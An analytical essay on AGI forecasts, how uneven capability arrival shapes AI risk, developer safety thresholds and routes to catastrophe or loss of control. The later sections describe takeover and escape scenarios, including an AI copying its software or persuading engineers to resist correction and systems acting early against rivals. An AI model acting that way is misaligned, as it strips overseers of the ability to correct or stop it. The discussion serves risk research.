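In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI more loosely as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. That puts the median answer around 2029.

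Other definitions include physical work. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which covers plumbing as well as accounting. It asks a separate question about every occupation. The table adds two questions from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events.

| Definition | Physical work? | Forecasters | 50% date |
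|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | No | Public, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, score above 95% | No | Khoja, October 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Cybernews | No | 103 researchers, October 2026 | About 2029 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Yes | Public, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
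| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Including physical work doesn't reliably mean a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes it and gets 2050, while AI Impacts includes it by asking about every task and gets 2042. The performance standard matters at least as much, since beating nine in ten professionals in every office job is much harder than matching one well-trained person on many tasks. The forecasters also differ, and in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training who look at the same data often disagree widely even when they use the same definition.

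To measure how much time physical work adds to a forecast, someone would have to ask the same people about two definitions that differ only in whether they include physical work. None of these surveys did that, though Metaculus comes closest.

### Metaculus's two questions

A user called Anthony (2020) opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. The criteria below for weakly general AI come from an early version of that question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The criteria for general AI come from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site.

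| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on working out what pronouns refer to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
| Mathematics or programming | A 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
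| Sight and action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, with under 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari with a robot, from written instructions |

Only the general question includes a robot task. The weaker question still requires perception, because the system has to see the exam pages and the game. Both include a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which, so both require some influence on people. Each question also requires a single system that can, for example, explain its own answers, which rules out a collection of narrow programs.

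The medians have moved closer together over the past year.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The difference between two median dates is generally not the median lag, so a drop in that difference from nearly six years to about three doesn't show that forecasters now expect robots to lag by about three years.

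| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2033 | 1 year |

The medians are five years apart, but this forecaster sees a two-thirds chance that the lag will be only one year. Metaculus would have to ask for the expected lag directly to learn it.

It does this for a different pair of events, the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer in October 2026 was 28.1 months. Adding that to the date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Taken literally, these dates mean that superintelligence would arrive before a robot that could build the model car or pass the other tests. Some forecasters may expect that, but the superintelligence question had only 357 forecasters, compared with about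 1,900 for general AI, and adding medians is as unreliable as subtracting them.

The robot is one of several differences between the two AGI questions. General AI also requires a longer Turing test, broad exam knowledge and programming. But a system might fail some conditions for weakly general AI for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more. So the "stronger" system could in principle come first.

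In October 2026, forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance that by 23 September a developer had already announced a system that qualifies as weakly general AI. This could be reasonable, because the official date is when the developer first describes the system, even if the judges accept it much later. Old forecasts that nobody updated could also explain the 25%.

The robot task is easier than ordinary factory work in that one successful demonstration is enough. Suppose the car took 200 steps and any mistake ruined it. A robot that got each step right 99% of the time would finish 13% of its attempts, so its developers could expect a success in about eight tries. At 95% per step, they would need more than 28,000. A system could therefore satisfy the general question while being far too unreliable to sell. It would still need much better hands than the robots of 2026, which often fail to screw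 in a light bulb.

### Every task or every job

AI Impacts' surveys show a much larger gap. Katja Grace has directed four editions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2024 edition came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the robot systems described above existed. The dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the 2024 edition, and from Sarma and colleagues.

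| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

One objection is that these dates are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

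Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but it doesn't fit AI Impacts' definition, which requires only that machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone buys them.

In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants received the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same population, and a gap of 56 years is far too large to come from who happened to get which question. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the wording must have changed how people thought about the problem. According to Portfolio, the survey's analysts can't fully explain how.

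The two wordings may bring different examples to mind. A researcher who reads "every task" may picture writing, coding and analysis, while one who reads "every occupation" may picture surgeons, nurses and electricians. If so, part of the gap reflects an expected delay in physical work. The survey can't confirm this, because both definitions include physical work and nobody asked respondents what they had pictured.

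The analysis also adds uncertainty. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If someone's latest answer is a 30% chance by 2075, their 50% date has to come from the curve. This problem especially affects a date as distant as 2098. The choice between asking for a year and asking for a probability also shifts results by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

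The sample also has limits. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in six leading AI venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. That might make the dates too late or too early, but it affects both questions, so it can't explain the gap between them. The surveys are better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than of the accuracy of either date.

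### The arithmetic of joint dates

A definition that requires several capabilities is met only when the last one arrives. Suppose perception, reasoning and physical manipulation each have a 50% chance of reaching some standard by 2040. The chance of having all three by then also depends on how their dates are related.

Suppose perception, reasoning and manipulation each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. If their dates are independent, the chance that all three arrive by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If they always arrive together, both chances are 50%. If there is an even chance that they share one date and an even chance that their dates are independent, the chance of all three is about 31% and the chance of at least one is about 69%.

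| Relationship between the dates | All three by 2040 | At least one by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Even chance of sharing one date | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| Always together | 50% | 50% |

If *n* abilities are independent and each has probability *p* of arriving by a given date, the probability that all of them arrive by then is *pⁿ*, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A forecaster who gives each of the four conditions in Metaculus's general question an independent 50% chance of being met by 2030 should therefore put the chance of all four being met by then at about 6%.

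The same arithmetic can put many years between the first arrival and the last. Suppose each ability is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2030 to the start of 2050, so each has a median date of 2040. If the dates are independent, the chance that all three have arrived reaches 50% when each has a 79.4% chance of having arrived, which happens late in 2045. The median date for the first arrival is early in 2034, nearly 12 years before the median for the last, although no ability is expected to be later than the others.

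The chance that AI has all three abilities by a given year can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. If perception has a 90% chance by that year, reasoning 80% and physical manipulation 30%, the joint chance is at most 30%. If the dates are independent, it is 21.6%, or 72% if the definition leaves out physical manipulation.

The three capabilities are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same chips, money and research methods help all of them. The chance of having all three is therefore 72% multiplied by the chance of physical manipulation given that the other two have arrived. If their arrival raises that chance from 30% to 40%, the joint figure becomes 28.8%, just below the 30% ceiling. Scores on screen-based tests are strongly correlated, which suggests that perception and reasoning are linked, but there is no comparable evidence for robots.

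The strength of that link depends partly on why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards blaming the robots' brains rather than their bodies. If she is right, better reasoning and perception should bring the date for physical work forward. They will help less if the problem is motors or touch sensors. The other side of the conversation estimates that going from a fully humanlike prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. So a definition that requires widespread physical work could be met much later than one that a single prototype can satisfy.

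### Whether experts got the order right

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, also covered individual tasks. A few dozen researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each one.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | About 2022 | Sunday Robotics claimed 99.1% success in 2026, but a success rate doesn't show speed |
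| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | No robot seems to have done this by November 2026 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | About 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in 2025 on an exam where the best student got 90 |

The researchers expected laundry about 28 years before the Putnam, but AI reached the Putnam standard first, unless an earlier laundry robot went unnoticed. They correctly ordered the two physical tasks (laundry is ahead of LEGO) and the two written ones (essays came before the Putnam). They got the order wrong for all four pairs that combined a physical task with a written one.

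Four tasks are a small sample, and the developer reported the Putnam result itself, using problems that were already public. But later forecasts also underestimated mathematics. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks as of June 2022. They predicted 73.0% for recognising actions in video, close to the actual 75.3%, but only 12.7% for competition mathematics, where the result was 50.3%.

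The pattern continued with harder problems. In a survey, forecasters predicted what the best FrontierMath score would be at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that AI had already passed their median prediction by the end of 2024, when OpenAI reported 24% for o3. Epoch AI later measured only about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, so the forecast was less wrong than it first appeared.

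Robotics forecasts were too optimistic mainly about manipulation. Epoch AI reports that robots already deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remain in the laboratory. Forecasters who now expect all physical work to be automated last risk being too pessimistic about machines that mostly need to move around.

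The 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that sounded like a popular musician's new release, and download and fine-tune a language model. Because all three tasks are on-screen, these forecasts can't yet show whether researchers have learned to predict which physical and on-screen tasks AI will manage first.

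We can't tell whose AGI date to believe from how well they predict benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 benchmark scores about equally well. Two forecasters can expect the same scores and still disagree about AGI by decades if only one of them thinks high scores mean AI can do most real work.

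## How risk grows when capabilities arrive one at a time

Many harms need only one or two abilities, so they can come long before AGI. A face recogniser that can't plan anything can still help a government track its critics. The order in which capabilities arrive therefore affects which harms come first and how suddenly the total danger rises.

### A model with four pathways

A pathway to harm is a sequence of steps leading to a specific harm, and each step requires certain capabilities at certain levels. If AI reaches the level of capability *i* that pathway *j* requires at time *tᵢⱼ*, the pathway opens at

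*Tⱼ* = max(*t₁ⱼ*, *t₂ⱼ*, …),

which is the latest of those dates.

Nuclear engineers use similar logic in fault trees. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a fault tree starts from an accident and works back through its possible causes. An AND gate means that every cause below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A minimal cut set is a group of failures that together produce the accident, but would not if any one of them were missing. In the pathway model, each pathway's list of required capabilities is like a minimal cut set, so removing any one capability blocks the pathway. Jackson and colleagues warn that the method suits reactors better than AI, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, while general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed.

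Suppose there are four pathways, and each causes a fixed amount of expected harm per year once it is open. The amounts are invented.

| Pathway | Capabilities it requires | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people through cameras | Perception | 10 |
| Fraud that adapts to each victim | Reasoning, influence on people | 20 |
| Theft by robot | Perception, physical manipulation | 10 |
| Sabotage by robot | Perception, reasoning, physical manipulation | 40 |

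Now suppose the four capabilities arrive two years apart, in one of two orders.

| Year | Arrives in order A | Opens | Annual harm | Arrives in order B | Opens | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Perception | Tracking | 10 | Physical manipulation | Nothing | 0 |
| 2032 | Reasoning | Nothing | 10 | Influence on people | Nothing | 0 |
| 2034 | Influence on people | Fraud | 30 | Reasoning | Fraud | 20 |
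| 2036 | Physical manipulation | Theft, sabotage | 80 | Perception | Tracking, theft, sabotage | 80 |

In both orders, risk rises in steps to 80 units a year. Total harm before 2036 is 100 units in order A, where tracking comes first, but only 40 in order B, where fraud comes first. However, order B has the larger final jump, 60 units a year instead of 50, and people have had less practice dealing with AI harms when it comes.

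A new capability opens the pathways whose other requirements are already met, so the last one to arrive opens every pathway that requires it. Perception's late arrival in order B is so disruptive because three of the four pathways need it. A major advance can also open no pathways, as reasoning does in order A, and observers might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

Real capabilities improve by degrees, and different attackers need different amounts of help, so the actual steps in risk would be smaller and more frequent. With enough pathways, they could approximate the smooth curve in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), where risk rises with capability. The curve would still be steep wherever many pathways depended on the same missing capability.

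People can also supply what AI lacks. A criminal already has eyes and hands, so AI only has to be good enough at what the criminal can't do. In the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, access to mid-2025 models didn't measurably increase the number who completed the core tasks.

### Harms from systems with only some abilities

Perception is enough for surveillance. In April 2019 The New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used face recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The software only had to label faces, because officials had already decided whom to look for. Face recognition can also do harm when it makes mistakes. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence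 photograph to a shop's security video.

Cyber intrusion requires reasoning and the use of software, but no cameras or robotic hands. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making four to six important decisions per campaign. Some passwords that Claude reported obtaining didn't work. The account is Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that it contained too little technical detail to check.

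Fraud depends on influencing people, but AI sometimes provides only the disguise. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be the firm's finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The software imitated their faces and voices and didn't need to understand the fraud.

Covert influence campaigns have had less visible success. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models. It said none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. Chatbots have since out-persuaded expert debaters in experiments, but the participants were paid to have the conversation. A propagandist first has to get people's attention, and a more persuasive model may not help much with that.

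Some weapons can find and strike a target without any general reasoning. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters, so it doesn't have to interpret images. Many newer drones in Ukraine use cameras. A person typically chooses the target, and software follows it for the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, although wartime figures are hard to verify.

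There is less evidence of weapons that choose human targets by themselves. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones and other weapons had pursued retreating fighters in Libya. It named the Kargu-2 drone, which it described as programmed to attack without a connection to an operator. But the panel didn't establish that any drone had selected its own target or killed anyone. The poor dexterity of current robots offers little protection against such weapons, because destroying a vehicle takes far less dexterity than repairing one.

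### Developers' thresholds

AI developers watch for some of these pathways by setting thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could create new routes. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the upper covers helping expert teams make new and far more destructive ones.

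| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Level 3 safeguards | Precautionary |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | High | Precautionary |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Critical | OpenAI declared the threshold reached |
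| September 2026 | Anthropic, its latest models | Chemical and biological weapons | Lower threshold but not upper | Anthropic's own assessment |

"Precautionary" means that the developer treated the model as having crossed the threshold because it couldn't show that the model was below it. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats that model as High in cybersecurity on the same basis. These dates mark when a company stopped being confident that a model was safe without extra protection, which may be before the dangerous ability arrived.

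In August 2026 OpenAI said of GPT-6 Astra, too, only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), however, it names Astra as the first model to reach that level. Anthropic has drawn finer distinctions in biology. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but places the model below the upper threshold.

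OpenAI's models reached the High level in biology about seven months before they did in cyber, but they then reached Critical in cyber first. No developer seems to have declared that its models have crossed its top biological threshold. Under the pathway model, a possible reason is that an attacker can complete a cyberattack entirely in software, while a biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory work. The comparison is loose because the companies define the levels separately for each domain and judge their own models.

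The thresholds also leave gaps. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks in April 2025, so the later evidence of expert-level persuasion didn't count towards any of its thresholds. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation of people that September. Testing one domain at a time can also miss combinations. A fraud might need moderate skill at both hacking and persuasion, and a model could have enough of each while staying below the threshold for either.

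### Capability as a source of risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how much harm to expect. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. A capability can be a risk only as a cause, because a person, or a system acting by itself, still has to use it harmfully and succeed.

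For deliberate misuse, a simple formula separates the parts:

expected harm = *N* × *s* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the damage per success. Suppose there are 200 attempts, each success costs $5 million, and a new model raises the success rate from 1% to 4%. Expected harm rises from $10 million to $40 million. If the developer restricts the model so that only a tenth of the attempts can use it, the figure is $13 million. The capability is the same in both cases.

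Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue similarly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that greater capability doesn't translate directly into greater danger. Their equations list different factors for different pathways to harm. Misuse depends on the model's capability, its access to tools, harmful human intent and the weakness of safeguards. When a system causes harm by itself, its autonomy and its ability to keep operating may also matter. They don't assign numbers to these factors, so the equations serve as a checklist and can't rank the dangers.

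Mixing up capabilities and harms also causes problems in surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. If organisations and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance that "dangerous capabilities" would lead to catastrophe within five years, and a 21.0% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would. But an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both categories, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so adding the two numbers would count some catastrophes twice.

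Both figures are probably high as estimates of mass death. The survey's definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses as well as a million deaths, and some of the experts had volunteered to take part. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but those are for disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people.

Capability thresholds are still useful even though capability isn't the same as risk, because a developer can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but nobody can survey the intentions of everyone who might use it. With hundreds of millions of users, *N* is unlikely to be zero. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained network, it can no longer restrict access.

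### Several routes to catastrophe

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, a laboratory builds a general system, which makes itself superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics can dispute any of these steps. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, replies in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that this is only one of several routes, any of which could end badly.

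A risk model is conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI as an example of a conjunctive model.

Sotala argues that an AI system able to cause enormous damage through biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation would be dangerous even if it were worse than people at most other things. He calls such an ability a "crucial capability", and his book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* says that one could appear at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence. He also points out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal.

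In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala distinguishes two levels of power. A decisive strategic advantage is enough to dominate the world, while a major strategic advantage is enough to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as serious worldwide damage with at least ten million deaths. AI could gain power through one system's rapid improvement, through many systems improving together, through crucial capabilities, or through people gradually handing over decisions. These routes can overlap. Sotala notes, for example, that an AI that had slowly become powerful might later find a way to become far more powerful.

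AI systems might also act before they were likely to succeed. If several systems were competing, one with a small chance of success might conclude that waiting would only let a rival go first. In that scenario, the early attempts fail but still do catastrophic damage. The argument assumes systems that have their own goals and can reason about their rivals, so it doesn't apply to a face recogniser or a guided drone.

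Each route to catastrophe is a chain of conditions, so listing more routes doesn't automatically make catastrophe more likely. Suppose there are five routes, each with four steps, and each step has a 50% chance of happening. A single route has a 6.25% chance of reaching the end. If all the steps are independent, the chance that at least one route reaches the end is 27.6%. If the routes share three of their steps, such as developers ignoring the same warning signs, that chance falls to 12.1%. Shared steps are also good places to intervene, because blocking one closes all five routes. Sotala's list is therefore more useful for finding things to prevent than for estimating the total risk.

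### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh makes a different distinction, between two ways AI could cause extinction or a permanent collapse. In a decisive catastrophe, an extremely powerful system causes one abrupt, enormous event. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken institutions over years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative kind doesn't need a superintelligence, so it could come from partial systems like those already in use.

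Kasirzadeh's thought experiment is set in 2040. Fake media has ruined public debate, criminals can hijack household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Because a huge attack is the trigger, the scenario is closer to a decisive catastrophe than her labels suggest.

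*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a clearer alternative, because it doesn't depend on a final shock. In its scenario, institutions gradually stop serving people as AI replaces humans in the economy, culture and government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a slow "whimper" of this general kind in 2002.

One objection to Kasirzadeh is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity failing to recover. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and she cites the speed at which COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly. It isn't evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies reopened and trade recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki separate these two claims:

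*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*),

where *E* is a permanent loss, *C* is a worldwide catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss after one. If *P*(*C*) is 10% and *Q* is 98%, the first term is only 0.2%. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second term, so even excellent disaster recovery wouldn't prevent it.

Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms will interact. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity makes her account more realistic, and she recommends monitoring for early signs of instability. But monitoring requires knowing which levels are dangerous, and she leaves setting those levels to later work.

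Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts only make things worse, whereas real people organise, protest and change how they use a technology. The criticism is strong, although Jedlička slightly overstates Kasirzadeh's position. Her diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she expects society's ability to correct itself to decline.

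A calculation shows why that decline matters. Suppose AI adds *h* units of damage each year and society repairs a fraction *k* of the existing damage. The total then approaches *h*/*k*. If *h* is 2 and *k* is 0.2, damage levels off at 10, and a society that collapses at 15 is safe. If institutions are weaker and *k* is only 0.1, the limit is 20. Starting from zero, damage then passes 15 in the fourteenth year, even though AI still adds only 2 units a year.

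Kasirzadeh's argument depends on *k* falling, and Jedlička gives reasons why it might not. But he expects that public reaction, though sometimes calming, could also add to *h*, because fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

### Whether gradual arrival gives time to adapt

If capabilities arrive one at a time, early and limited harms could teach people how to prevent worse ones. This has sometimes happened. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in a primary election. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission announced that existing restrictions on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. Detroit took longer to respond to Robert Williams's arrest. In 2024, more than four years after it, the city settled his lawsuit and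 agreed that police wouldn't arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

In the pathway model, adaptation raises the level of capability that an attacker needs. Sotala makes this point about biological attacks, where the dangerous level of skill depends on the strength of the world's defences. A pathway can therefore close again if defences improve faster than attackers' tools. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected adaptation to help only partly. They thought practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 12% in two categories, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", which is more than half the original figure.

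Lessons from one harm may not apply to the next. In order A of the example, by 2036 people have lived with camera tracking for six years and AI fraud for two. They would have learned a good deal about privacy and scams but much less about robots that commit sabotage.

Some harms also give almost no warning, because many steps have to go right before anything happens. For example, an attack might have 20 steps and fail if any one of them goes wrong.

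| Success rate per step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 81.8% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90%, which looks like a modest gain on a benchmark, makes successful attacks about ten times as common. Defenders who count only successful attacks would see very little until late. They would learn more from failed attempts, if they could detect them and victims reported them.

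Because AI models can be copied, there is less time to prepare for their misuse. A company can run a new model on thousands of machines within hours, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public, but each hospital or bank has to repair its own systems. Robots spread more slowly because somebody has to build each one, so the gradual arrival of capabilities should give more time to prepare for physical harms than for cyberattacks. OpenAI's cyber assessments went from High to Critical in about seven months. Sarma and colleagues warn that if capabilities advance this decade as fast as some forecasters expect, annual reviews will be too slow. They recommend agreeing in advance on signs that should prompt a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

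Such signs are of little use against harms that build up without any obvious incident. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why people overlook these harms: they produce no vivid event, their causes are hard to identify, and they are difficult to measure. In the paper's example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer might pass a safety check, but months of them could make the person more isolated. The person might also be using the assistant because they were already isolated, so even a clear association between use and isolation wouldn't show which caused the other.

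Li and colleagues don't claim that this is happening on a large scale, and they mention research in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions. Averages could hide both effects. If an assistant helped half its users and harmed the other half equally, the average change would be zero. Detecting small effects also requires very large studies. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each. An effect of that size could still matter if hundreds of millions of people used the product.

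Li and colleagues recommend following the same users over time instead of checking answers one by one. This is the right kind of evidence, but it takes years to collect. During a five-year study, developers would replace the models being studied many times.

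## Whether loss of control requires every capability

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can readily stop or correct them. It differs from harms that people can still stop, as when a city switches off face recognition it regrets buying or a bank blocks a fraudster's account. Some researchers argue that the danger comes mainly from systems with high levels of several abilities at once. If they are right, uneven progress gives people a good deal of protection until the last missing ability arrives.

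How much protection a missing capability gives depends on what counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared definitions, which differ on how capable the AI must be and whether people could ever regain control. They propose three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and can be contained, though this may take a great deal of money and effort. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. An AI system that lacks some capabilities might be unable to cause extinction but still cause a disaster that takes months to contain.

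### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *At the threshold*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (acting independently), generality (the breadth of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He wrote that only people combined high levels of all three, and he expects AI to be most powerful and most dangerous when it does the same.

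Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use the same scheme in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They write that AlphaFold is very good at predicting protein shapes but has neither autonomy nor generality, while a robotic lawn mower works by itself but is neither general nor intelligent. Both are easy to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but they consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it would lack generality.

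A self-driving car would see its surroundings, plan a route and steer through traffic. An office agent that can only type has fewer of these abilities. But if it can do research, write code and spend money for days without supervision, it is far more general than the car and, if generality is what makes a system dangerous, more dangerous too. The number of abilities a system has among perception, reasoning and physical manipulation is therefore a poor guide to whether people could lose control of it.

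The car example is convincing about deliberate escape. To resist correction, the car would have to work out that its maker can disable it and then prevent that, such as by copying its software elsewhere or persuading an engineer not to do it. It would not learn any of this by learning to drive. However, a faulty update sent overnight to a million cars could cause thousands of crashes before anyone stopped it. Stix and colleagues call such failures "pure malfunctions" and think they might happen occasionally even if developers knew how to give AI the right goals.

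Software also doesn't need to be intelligent to outlast attempts to remove it. Conficker, a computer worm from 2008, infected millions of machines. An industry group blocked the web addresses it used to get instructions, but hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it years later. People had lost control of Conficker, but it had gained no power over them, because without new instructions it could do little except copy itself.

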